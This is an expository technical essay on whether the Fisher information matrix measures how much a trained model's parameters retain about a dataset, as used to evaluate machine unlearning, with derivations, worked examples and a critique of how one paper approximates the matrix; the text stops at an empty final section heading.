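# Using the Fisher information matrix to measure how much information model parameters retain about a dataset

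## What it means for a model's parameters to retain information about data

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply a statistical model's probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. Ronald A. Fisher developed the ideas behind it in the 1920s as part of a theory of estimation. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, Becker and Liebig (2022) propose the matrix as the most suitable formal notion of the information a trained model holds about a dataset, and they use it to check whether a procedure for deleting training data from a model has worked. Whether the matrix measures this information depends on what "information in the parameters" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

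### Models, likelihood and training

A model, in this setting, is a conditional probability distribution p(y|x). Given an input x, such as a photograph of a handwritten digit, it assigns a probability to every possible label y, in this case the ten digits. A list of numbers called the parameters (or, in a neural network, the weights), usually written θ, determines these probabilities for every input.

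The log-likelihood of one example is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum over its examples. The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters θ. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that parameter alone increases. Training searches for parameters that make the log-likelihood of the training data high. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random parameters, then repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short step along the batch's average score. Engineers usually describe training as minimising a loss, which is commonly the negative log-likelihood.

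Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, worked through one of the simplest cases, a population with an unknown proportion θ of successes. With h successes and t failures, the log-likelihood is h log θ + t log(1 − θ). Its derivative, the score, is h/θ − t/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = h/(h + t). If a bent coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the trained model therefore has a single parameter, 0.7. A coin is much simpler than a neural network, but we can work out everything about it exactly.

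### Unlearning and the retrained model

Developers sometimes have to remove data from a trained model, commonly to comply with data-protection law or to resolve copyright and licensing disputes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have personal data erased. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the forget set's influence from the trained model. The surest alternative is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set. Because this new model is not trained on the forget set, it serves as the reference for judging whether unlearning succeeded. Retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive.

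Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning precisely, using retraining as the reference. Because training is random, both unlearning and retraining produce a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are the same, and approximate when the distance between them, on a stated measure, is within a stated tolerance. They want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal, and to use other names, such as suppression or refusal, for work that only stops a model from producing certain outputs.

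A model's parameters can retain information that its outputs don't reveal. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, imagine a digit classifier that is supposed to forget the digit 9. Deleting the output for 9 prevents the classifier from giving that answer, but the earlier layers keep whatever information they held about images of 9. Conversely, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), removing information from the parameters does not guarantee anything about the outputs, because generative models generalise beyond the exact contents of their training data.

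### One file of weights and no probabilities

In information theory, the information that one quantity gives about another is how much it reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the data and W the weights, their mutual information is I(X; W) = H(X) − H(X|W). The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about the data before anyone looks at the weights, and H(X|W) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both terms are averages over many possible datasets and training runs, but an auditor has only one dataset and one file of weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that nobody can measure an entropy from a single sample. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty but still use the word "information" liberally.

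Applying the formulas anyway gives infinite values. In *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare training with and without one example. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome. With a fixed random seed, repeating either training run gives the same weights. If the two sets of weights differ at all, their distributions do not overlap and the divergence is infinite. The researchers therefore add Gaussian noise to the weights. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2σ².

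Adding noise makes the measured information depend on the noise level, which the analyst picks. In the coin example, removing one of the seven heads moves the parameter from 0.7 to 6/9, about 0.667. With noise of 0.1, the missing toss accounts for 0.056 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With noise of 0.01, it accounts for 5.6 nats, a hundred times as much. The figure is therefore meaningful only when the noise level is given with it.

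Morris and colleagues use compression to avoid this problem. A model holds information about a text if having the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits than they could without it. They trained language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any saving had to come from memorising the strings. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a recent model of that size whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes.

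### Three questions about information

Fisher asked how much a statistician can learn about an unknown parameter from a set of data. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, calls Fisher's 1922 paper arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics of the twentieth century. In it, Fisher described the purpose of statistics as reducing data by replacing a mass of observations with a few quantities that keep the relevant information. Information was relevant if it helped estimate the parameters of an imagined infinite population from which the data are a random sample, and a good method would discard the rest. He returned to the logical basis of that imagined population in *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925).

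Fisher measured information by the accuracy it allows. If an estimation method has twice the probable error of the best method in large samples, it needs four times as many observations to be equally accurate, so it uses only a quarter of the available information. In Fisher's more extreme example, lines drawn at random through a point cross a fixed straight line. The mean of a hundred crossings locates the centre of their distribution no better than a single crossing does, but the median of a large sample locates it fairly well. Using only the mean therefore loses information about the centre that the sample contains. The Fisher information matrix, which is computed from derivatives of the log-likelihood, extends this measure to many parameters at once.

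Fisher information usually measures how much observed data reveal about an unknown parameter. Someone auditing a trained model has the opposite problem, because they know the parameters exactly and want to find out how much those parameters reveal about the data. In *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021) treat the trained model as a random draw that depends on the data and ask how accurately an attacker could estimate the data from it. The resulting Fisher information matrix is about the data, so it differs from the usual one, and it exists only if training includes a suitable kind of randomness, such as noise added to the finished parameters.

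One can also define the information in a model's parameters by how precisely they must be stored. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, observe that if changing some weights leaves the loss unchanged, one could store those weights imprecisely or drop them, so one can naturally say that they contain no information about the task. The information in the weights is then the number of bits needed to store them just precisely enough to keep the loss low. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) derives Shannon's, Kolmogorov's and Fisher's notions of information as special cases of one such definition, and describes the Fisher version as information that the weights contain about the dataset. That description is easy to misread as a statement about what an attacker could recover, but the definition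 measures how many bits are needed for storage.

For the coin, the three questions have different answers. Ten tosses with seven heads give an estimate of the coin's true bias with a standard error of about 0.14. Someone who reads the parameter 0.7 and knows that there were ten tosses can infer that exactly seven were heads, which cuts the possible sequences from 1,024 to 120, but can infer nothing about the order of the tosses. One decimal place is more than enough precision for storing the parameter, because lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the log-likelihood of the ten tosses by only 0.22.

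### Residual information

Some of what an attacker could learn about the forget set was never secret, so unlearning should target only what the weights add to inferences that the retain set already supports. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a dataset of faces, where anyone can infer without access to the model that the faces in the forget set probably have two eyes. Residual information is therefore what an unlearned model reveals about the forget set beyond what the retrained model would reveal.

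Suppose the person who made one of the coin tosses, a head, asks for it to be deleted. Six heads and three tails remain, and the retrained parameter is 0.667. An observer who sees the nine retained tosses would already give the missing toss a two-thirds probability of being a head, and no unlearning method can prevent that. But if the developer leaves the parameter at 0.7, an observer who also knows that there were ten tosses can multiply 0.7 by ten to get seven heads, subtract the six retained heads, and be certain that the missing toss was a head. The residual information is what the observer gains in going from a two-thirds probability to certainty, about 0.6 of a bit. Moving the parameter from 0.7 to 0.667 removes this information but changes the log-likelihood of the original ten tosses by less than 0.03, so a parameter change that barely affects the loss can determine whether someone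 can reconstruct the deleted data with certainty.

Golatkar and colleagues formalize this idea by comparing two distributions of weights. The first comes from training on all the data and then applying the unlearning procedure. The second comes from training on the retain set alone and then applying some procedure that doesn't use the forget set. If the divergence between the two distributions is zero, no function of the weights can distinguish them. A model that retains nothing also passes this test, so one has to check accuracy on the retain set separately.

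The definition also determines when a skill counts as evidence of retained information. Yoon and colleagues consider a model that a developer trained on mathematical reasoning traces without permission. After unlearning, the model may refuse every question in that collection and still solve hard problems of the same kind. This is a failure of unlearning only if a model retrained without the traces lacks the skill. Morris and colleagues similarly note that if a training example gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, a model that can do arithmetic might produce the answer without having stored it.

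Several recent evaluations score an unlearned model by comparing it with a retrained one. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) defines residual knowledge as a ratio between the two models' behaviour around forget examples, which equals one under exact unlearning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds the gap between the two models' accuracies on the forget set to the gap on the retain set. Under both measures, performing worse on the forget set than the retrained model does also counts as an error.

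Retraining without the data does not give a single reference model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran identical unlearning on one of the datasets. The resulting loss of accuracy on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. Their argument covers only methods that rely solely on gradients from the data to be forgotten, so it remains open what other methods can achieve. Measurements should therefore use several retrained models, with different random seeds and the original order of training stages. A difference smaller than the spread among these models should not count as evidence.

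### Four requirements for a measure

After exact deletion, a usable measure must take the same value as it does for a model retrained without the deleted data. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) shows that a popular kind of score, based on membership inference attacks, can fail this requirement. These attacks are programs that predict whether an example was in the training data. They make mistakes, so a retrained model need not get the lowest attack score, even though retraining gives the best possible result. Tu, Hu and Ma therefore average the score over data splits in which every example appears equally often in the forget set and in an unused test set. This cancels the attack's biases, and the retrained model scores exactly zero. Becker and Liebig's score has no such reference value. They accept that in most cases even retraining will fall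 short of the score's theoretical optimum, because the model generalises from the remaining data, and that it is hard to know what value to aim for.

In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer who had the retrained model would not need unlearning, so they want a score that works without one. That is reasonable for everyday use, but a measure should still agree with retraining wherever the two can be compared, as they can on small models.

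The measure must also fall only when information is lost. Yoon and colleagues explain that word overlap between a model's answers and the reference answers fails this requirement, because a blanket refusal drives it towards zero, while a retrained model may still give partly correct answers. Reversible changes are a stricter test. If a developer multiplies the final layer's weights by ten, the model's probabilities become more extreme, but anyone who knows the factor can divide by ten again, so no information is lost. Hannun and colleagues prove that no processing of a finished model can raise their measure. A reversible change therefore cannot lower it either, because undoing the change would then raise it. Miao and colleagues go further and ask that a score stay steady through later training on unrelated data. That seems too strong for a measure of information, since later training may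 overwrite some of the information.

A measure of how much information the parameters retain should not change when the same function is written with different weights. Fisher raised this kind of objection in 1922 against assuming in advance that all values of an unknown proportion are equally likely. A coin can be described by its chance of heads θ or by an angle φ with sin φ = 2θ − 1. After a single toss that lands heads, the average estimate of θ is 2/3 if every θ was assumed equally likely, but 3/4 if every φ was. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer in both descriptions. Many neural networks can also be rewritten in infinitely many ways, because they contain units that pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias that feed such a unit, and halving the weights that lead out of it, doesn't change the network's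 outputs.

It is safe to require an unchanged value only for rewritings that someone could choose without seeing the data, such as doubling and halving. A malicious developer could hide a copy of the forget set in digits of the weights too small to affect any output, and a measure based only on the function would miss it. For a similar reason, Harutyunyan and colleagues separate the information that the weights contain from the information that the network uses in its predictions.

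Finally, a measure of retained information must be computable with less work than retraining the model. Exact Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description, is uncomputable, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from model likelihoods. Tu and colleagues replace their average over all data splits with a test that takes less computation. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so Becker and Liebig keep only the diagonal.

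## The two formulas for the Fisher matrix and when they agree

Textbooks give two formulas for the Fisher matrix. One averages products of the log-likelihood's first derivatives, and the other averages its negative second derivatives, which measure how sharply it curves. The formulas agree when the average runs over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, but generally not when it runs over the labels recorded in a dataset. This matters for unlearning because Becker and Liebig define their measure with second derivatives but compute it from first derivatives at recorded labels.

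### Deriving the identity

Take a model with a single parameter θ and fix one input x. Write p for the probability of a label y, and p′ and p″ for its first and second derivatives with respect to θ. The score s is the derivative of log p, so the chain rule gives

s = p′/p

Differentiating once more, with the quotient rule, gives

(log p)″ = p″/p − (p′/p)² = p″/p − s²

and reversing the signs gives

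−(log p)″ = s² − p″/p

This equation holds for each label separately. Now average both sides over all possible labels, weighting each label by the probability p that the model assigns to it. In the last term, the weight p cancels the p in the denominator:

Σ p · (p″/p) = Σ p″ = (Σ p)″ = (1)″ = 0

The probabilities of all the labels sum to one whatever the value of θ, so the sum has no curvature. Writing E for the weighted average, or expectation, we are left with

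E[−(log p)″] = E[s²]

The same cancellation shows that the average score is zero, so E[s²] is also the variance of the score.

With many parameters, the score's outer product ssᵀ replaces s². The outer product is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the score's i-th and j-th entries. A table of second partial derivatives, called the Hessian and written ∇²p, replaces p″. The steps are otherwise the same. For a dataset, one adds up the matrices of the individual inputs:

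F(θ) = Σₓ E[ssᵀ] = Σₓ E[−∇² log p(y|x)]

This formula does not use the recorded labels, so changing all the labels in a forget set without changing the parameters would leave the Fisher matrix the same.

The derivation needs p to have second derivatives at θ, a set of possible labels that does not change with θ, and a sum that one can differentiate term by term. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which exponentiates the logits (the network's raw outputs) and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. Every label then has a positive probability, and the sum over labels has finitely many terms, so only differentiability needs checking. In networks with units that turn negative inputs into zero, differentiability fails only at parameters where some unit's input is exactly zero.

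A standard counterexample is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ and the average squared score is 1/θ². The negative second derivative of the log density is −1/θ². The two formulas give opposite signs because the range of possible values grows with θ.

### What changes with recorded labels

The cancellation works only if each label's weight in the average equals the probability that the model gives it. A dataset usually has a single recorded label for each input, so there is nothing to average over and the term p″/p survives. Adding up over the recorded pairs gives

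observed information = empirical Fisher − Σ ∇²p(y|x) / p(y|x)

The leftover sum need not be zero. The observed information also differs from the Fisher matrix. As *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) points out, both average the same second derivative, but the observed information uses recorded labels and the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model.

For the coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses, the Fisher information, the observed information and the empirical Fisher are all equal at the trained parameter, θ = 0.7. Each toss has a Fisher value of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so ten tosses give 47.6. (The standard error of the estimate is 1/√47.6, or about 0.14.) The squared scores of the recorded tosses add up to 7/0.7² + 3/0.3², which is also 47.6, because the trained probability of heads equals the observed frequency. At θ = 0.6, the Fisher value is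 41.7, while the observed information and the empirical Fisher are both 38.2. Those two stay equal because the probability of heads is θ itself, whose second derivative is zero.

### A logistic model with one weight

In a logistic model, the probability is an S-shaped function of the parameter, so the leftover term no longer vanishes. For a model with one weight w and input x = 1, the probability of label 1 is π = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The score is 1 − π if the label is 1 and −π if the label is 0. The negative second derivative is π(1 − π) for either label.

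Suppose the recorded label is 1 and the weight is 2.2, so that π = 0.9. The Fisher value and the observed information are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher is the squared score at the recorded label, 0.1² = 0.01. If the weight is −2.2 instead, the probability of the recorded label falls to 0.1. The Fisher value is still 0.09, but the empirical Fisher is 0.9² = 0.81.

The two formulas agree again when we average over labels drawn from the model. At π = 0.9, label 1 has probability 0.9 and a squared score of 0.01, while label 0 has probability 0.1 and a squared score of 0.81. The average squared score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The leftover term p″/p is −0.08 for label 1 and 0.72 for label 0, which averages to zero under the same probabilities.

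The same pattern holds in any two-class model, however many weights it has. For a single example, both matrices are multiples of the outer product of the logit's gradient with itself. If the model gives the recorded label probability q, the multiple is q(1 − q) for the Fisher matrix and (1 − q)² for the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher is therefore the Fisher matrix times (1 − q)/q, the odds against the recorded label. These odds are 1/9 when q is 0.9 and 9 when q is 0.1. If the model has memorised an example and gives its label probability 0.999, the empirical Fisher is 999 times smaller than the Fisher matrix.

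### How close the Fisher matrix is to the Hessian of the loss

The observed information is the Hessian of the loss, so it describes how the loss on the recorded data curves around the trained parameters. To compare it with the Fisher matrix, write z for the logit of a two-class model and y for the recorded label, 0 or 1. Applying the chain rule twice gives, for one parameter,

−(log p)″ = π(1 − π)(z′)² + (π − y)z″

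Only the last term contains the label. If the model draws the label, y averages to π and the last term averages to zero, so the other term must be the Fisher value. Over a dataset, therefore,

observed information = Fisher matrix + Σ (π − y)∇²z

The residual π − y is the difference between the prediction and the label. With more classes, each class has its own residual, and the last term sums the contributions of all the logits.

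*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that this split holds whenever the network's outputs are the "natural parameters" of a suitable family of distributions. This includes softmax classification and regression with squared error, but not a regression network that outputs a mean and the logarithm of a variance. In Martens's example, such a network predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the recorded value is 2. The Hessian with respect to the two outputs then has negative curvature in some direction, which a Fisher matrix cannot have because it is an average of outer products.

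The residual term is exactly zero when the logit is a linear function of the parameters, as in logistic regression. It is also small when the residuals are small or cancel one another. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a bound. If no logit curves by more than β in any direction, the residual term changes the curvature in any direction by at most β times the sum of the absolute residuals. (Their proposition squares the left-hand side, but their proof supports the version without the square.)

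They conclude that the Fisher matrix matches the Hessian when the model fits the data perfectly. But for classifiers, the Fisher matrix also shrinks as the fit improves. When the recorded label has probability 0.999, the residual is 0.001 in size and π(1 − π) is also about 0.001, so the residual term can be just as large relative to the Fisher matrix as it was before the fit improved.

In a ReLU network whose layers don't share weights, the observed information and the Fisher matrix have exactly the same diagonal, and so the same trace. Each logit is a linear function of any single weight, as long as no unit switches on or off, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. Only mixed derivatives between weights in different layers can be nonzero. If z = w₁w₂, for example, the second derivative with respect to w₁ is zero, but the mixed derivative is one. The residual term therefore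 changes only off-diagonal entries. The equality does not extend to networks with smooth activation functions or attention layers.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, compared all three matrices during training. They used five small architectures, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, on three image datasets, and shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. Early in training the Hessian differed in direction from the other two matrices, but all three soon became closely aligned. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian were also close in size, while the empirical Fisher was larger. So the residual term was minor in these networks for most of training, and the choice of labels in the squared scores made a bigger difference.

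### Why recorded labels are not a sample from the model

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not an empirical estimate of the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix contains an expectation over labels, which can be estimated by averaging over random labels drawn from the distribution in that expectation. The empirical Fisher uses the recorded labels instead, and these come from whatever process produced the data.

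More data do not fix this. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, someone estimates a population's mean by fitting a normal distribution with its variance fixed at 1. The Fisher value is 1 per observation. The empirical Fisher at the best fit is the variance of the data, so if the population's variance is 4, it approaches 4 as the number of observations grows. *More Optimal Fractional-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Optimization Problems* (2025) states that the empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher matrix by the law of large numbers. That law guarantees convergence to the average under the distribution that generated the data, which is the Fisher matrix only if the model has that distribution.

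The one-weight model shows how the gap depends on the mismatch. Suppose a dataset contains many copies of the input x = 1, and a fraction q of them have label 1. The average empirical Fisher is then q(1 − π)² + (1 − q)π², and subtracting the Fisher value π(1 − π) leaves

(q − π)(1 − 2π)

The gap is zero if the model is calibrated, meaning that the probability it assigns to label 1 matches how often label 1 occurs. It is also zero at π = 0.5, as Kunstner and colleagues note for logistic regression started from zero weights. At π = 0.9 the empirical Fisher is 0.01 if every recorded label is 1, and 0.17 if only 80% are. It is above the Fisher value when the model is overconfident and below it when the model is underconfident. Overconfident predictions would explain the larger empirical Fisher that Thomas and colleagues measured. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) also warns that the two matrices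 can differ significantly early in training or when a model is poorly calibrated.

Thomas and colleagues also prove that, in general, the squared distance between the two matrices is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. This divergence is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the two probabilities divided by the model's probability. If label 1 is certain, the divergence is 0.11 for a model that gives it probability 0.9 and 9 for one that gives it probability 0.1. A single label to which the model gives very low probability can dominate the sum, so a low average loss does not guarantee that the matrices are close. In their experiments, some networks with low training loss still had a large gap between the two matrices.

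The usual argument for using recorded labels is that the two formulas should roughly agree by the end of training. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), which concerns models that learn a series of tasks, reports a version of it from Chaudhry and colleagues. They say that calculating the expectation exactly takes too much compute, and that at a good optimum the model's distribution approaches the true distribution of labels, so the empirical Fisher should behave like the Fisher matrix. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, instead calls the correct label the logical choice because it matters most for the loss. This justification leaves out the size of the error. In the one-weight model, putting all the probability on the correct label changes the Fisher value from 0.09 to 0.01.

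Kunstner and colleagues explain that the argument from a good optimum requires some setting of the parameters to reproduce the true distribution of labels, and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for training to find that setting. Being near a minimum of the loss is not enough. They fitted logistic regression to 1,000 points from two clouds, one per class. The empirical Fisher at the minimum approximated the Fisher matrix well when the clouds had the same shape, as logistic regression assumes, but could be badly wrong when the shapes differed. The classifier was more accurate when the shapes differed (at least 85%, against 73%), so good accuracy is not evidence that the approximation holds.

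A large network may be flexible enough to represent the true distribution, but it can also fit almost every training label with near certainty. Kunstner and colleagues point out that each example's gradient is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher. Martens gives the example of a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, fitted to a single data point at 0. The Fisher is 1 for every θ, while the empirical Fisher is θ², which is zero at the best fit, θ = 0. In a classifier, both matrices shrink as confidence grows, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster. This makes it an awkward measure of retained information, because the examples that a network has memorised most firmly have the smallest values.

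### Conflicting names

The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings in the literature. Statisticians usually reserve "Fisher information" for an average over the whole population of inputs. Because that population is unknown, they average over the inputs in the dataset instead, still drawing the labels from the model, and call the result the empirical Fisher. Most machine-learning researchers call that same matrix the Fisher and use "empirical Fisher" for the version that uses the labels recorded in the dataset. Kunstner and colleagues consider the statisticians' usage more accurate but adopt the machine-learning convention so that more readers will understand them.

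*Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) states that the empirical Fisher does not depend on the true labels, and that it is a common misconception that one can simply insert them. This is true in the statisticians' sense of the term but false in the other. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by using longer names, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the model-label version the "type-I Fisher". Thomas and colleagues refuse to call the recorded-label version a Fisher matrix and instead describe it as the uncentred covariance of the gradients.

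| Matrix | What one averages | Labels | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix | Outer product of the score, or negative second derivative | Drawn from the model | "Empirical Fisher" (in statistics), "expected empirical" Fisher, "type-I Fisher" |
| Empirical Fisher | Outer product of the score | Recorded | "Observed empirical" Fisher, uncentred gradient covariance |
| Observed information | Negative second derivative | Recorded | Hessian of the loss |

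The term "Hessian" is ambiguous too. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much groups of training examples influence a model. It uses "Hessian" for the expected second derivative under the model's own labels, which equals the Fisher matrix by definition. The Hessian of the training loss uses the recorded labels instead, so it may not equal the Fisher matrix. Because papers use these terms differently, the safest way to find out which matrix a paper computed is to check where the labels in its code come from.

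### Becker and Liebig's equations 5 and 6

In their equation 5, Becker and Liebig define the information that the parameters θ carry about a dataset D as

E_θ[ Σ −∂² log p(y|x) / ∂θ∂θᵀ ]

where the sum runs over the pairs (x, y) in D. For practical reasons they replace this in equation 6 with

(1/|D|) Σ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ)²

where |D| is the number of examples. They call equation 6 an empirical approximation of the Fisher matrix, and present the change as a way to avoid expensive second derivatives. It in fact makes several changes at once.

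The expectation in equation 5 later disappears, but its meaning is already unclear in that equation, because the dataset has fixed the labels in the sum. If E_θ means that the model draws new labels for the same inputs, equation 5 is the Fisher matrix. If the labels stay as recorded, there is nothing random to average over, and equation 5 is the observed information. The two matrices have the same diagonal, and therefore the same trace, for the networks in the paper's experiments, because those networks consist of fully connected layers of rectified units followed by a softmax.

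Equation 6 replaces the second derivatives with squared first derivatives. The identity allows this only inside the expectation, which equation 6 omits. At recorded labels, the replacement leaves out the term Σ ∇²p/p and gives the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Becker and Liebig call this step the "Levenberg-Marquart approximation" and cite Martens for it. The Levenberg–Marquardt method is an algorithm for least-squares problems that multiplies derivatives of the model's outputs, whereas equation 6 squares derivatives of the log-likelihood. In the paper they cite, Martens warns that people often wrongly call the empirical Fisher "the Fisher, or even the Gauss-Newton".

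The off-diagonal entries also disappear, because equation 6 squares each derivative separately. This loses nothing if one only wants the trace.

Finally, equation 6 averages over the examples, while equation 5 sums over them, so the two differ by a factor of |D| even if every other step is exact. This factor cancels when comparing two models on the same forget set, but not when the forget sets differ in size.

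The one-weight model shows how much each change matters. Take a forget set of 100 copies of the input x = 1, all with label 1, and a model that gives this label probability 0.9. Equation 5 gives 9 on either reading of the expectation, and equation 6 gives 0.01. Equation 6 is smaller by a factor of 100 because it averages over the examples, and by a further factor of 9 because it uses the squared scores at the recorded labels. Suppose an unlearning procedure then lowers the label's probability to 0.1. Equation 5 still gives 9, but equation 6 rises to 0.81. The efficacy score, which is one divided by the trace of equation 6, therefore falls by a factor of 81 even though the Fisher matrix does not change.

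## Why the Fisher matrix is proposed as the information in the weights

Even a correctly computed Fisher matrix is useful for judging unlearning only if it measures information. Achille and colleagues make the strongest case that it does. They start from the idea that a weight holds more information the more the loss rises when the weight is disturbed, because such a weight has to be stored more precisely. The curvature of the loss measures how fast the loss rises, and under some conditions the Fisher matrix approximates that curvature.

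### From disturbances to a coding cost

This idea leaves open how large the disturbances should be and what distribution they should come from. Achille and colleagues settle both with two probability distributions over the weights. The analyst chooses the first, P, before seeing the data, and the second, Q, afterwards. Q describes how loosely one may specify the trained weights. The complexity of a dataset D is then

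E_Q[loss on D] + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the expected training loss, summed over the examples, when the weights are drawn at random from Q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, in nats, multiplied by a positive number β. A larger β favours coarse storage of the weights over accuracy. The information in the weights, for a given P and β, is the divergence from P of the Q that minimises the sum of the two terms.

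The divergence is a code length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and know P, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. A companion paper, *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, cites a 1993 result of Hinton and van Camp that the sender can do this in E_Q[loss] + KL(Q ‖ P) nats. Of these, KL(Q ‖ P) nats describe the weights, and E_Q[loss] nats correct their predictions.

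P and Q resemble the prior and posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics, but Achille and colleagues avoid those names. Training leaves one known set of weights, so a true posterior would have no spread. Q is a tool for measuring information, and it need not match how the weights vary across repeated training runs.

This complexity matters partly because it limits the loss on new data. Suppose there are N training examples, the loss on each example is at most 1, and β is above ½. Then the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees that, with high probability, the average loss on new examples is at most the complexity divided by N(1 − 1/(2β)), plus a small term that depends on the confidence level.

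Different choices of P give different kinds of information. Suppose that datasets come from a known distribution and that training turns each dataset into its own Q. Averaged over datasets,

average KL(Q ‖ P) = I(w; D) + KL(Q̄ ‖ P)

where Q̄ is the average of all the Qs and I(w; D) is Shannon's mutual information between the weights and the dataset. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when P equals Q̄. The best possible P therefore makes the average cost equal to the mutual information, and any other P makes it larger. To find Q̄, however, one would have to know the distribution of datasets and train on many of them. With only one dataset, Achille and colleagues instead use a P that ignores the data.

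### The Gaussian case

Let P be a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance λ² for each of the k weights and no correlations. Let Q be a normal distribution centred on the trained weights w*, with an unknown covariance matrix Σ. If w* is a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and a Taylor expansion gives

loss(w* + δ) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the disturbance and H is the Hessian of the loss. Averaging over disturbances with covariance Σ turns the last term into ½ tr(HΣ), where tr stands for the trace. The divergence between the two normal distributions is

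KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ [‖w*‖²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² + k log λ² − log det Σ − k]

The parts of the complexity that depend on Σ are therefore

½ tr(HΣ) + (β/2) [tr(Σ)/λ² − log det Σ]

Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives H + (β/λ²)I = βΣ⁻¹, and so

Σ = β(H + (β/λ²)I)⁻¹

The best noise is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow in directions where it is steep. Putting this Σ back into the divergence gives the information in the weights:

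½ log det(I + λ²H/β) + ½ [tr((I + λ²H/β)⁻¹) − k] + ‖w*‖²/(2λ²)

The leading term is the first, which sums ½ log(1 + λ²h/β) over the principal directions of the loss surface, where h is the curvature in each direction. The second term is a correction between −k/2 and 0. The third depends on the size of the weights, not on the curvature. The calculation relies on the Taylor expansion, so it holds only when β is small enough to keep the noisy weights close to w*.

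The table applies the formula to a single weight w with λ = β = 1.

| Curvature | Standard deviation of the best noise | Leading cost (nats) | Full cost, without w²/2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.31 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.11 |

A weight with curvature 100 requires about 1.81 nats and a weight with curvature 1 about 0.10, each plus w²/2. At high curvature, a hundredfold increase in curvature adds about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten, because the weight needs about one more decimal digit of precision.

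The constants in Achille and colleagues' paper differ from these because their proof omits the one-half in the Taylor expansion. Their best covariance is (β/2)(H + (β/(2λ²))I)⁻¹, which is the result above with β halved. In the example, this raises 1.81 nats to 2.15, and 0.10 to 0.22. Their final formula also subtracts k, where the divergence in their proof gives k/2. The companion paper keeps the one-half, which gives the covariance derived here. These differences don't affect the argument, but anyone comparing published values should check which constants the software uses.

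### When the Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian

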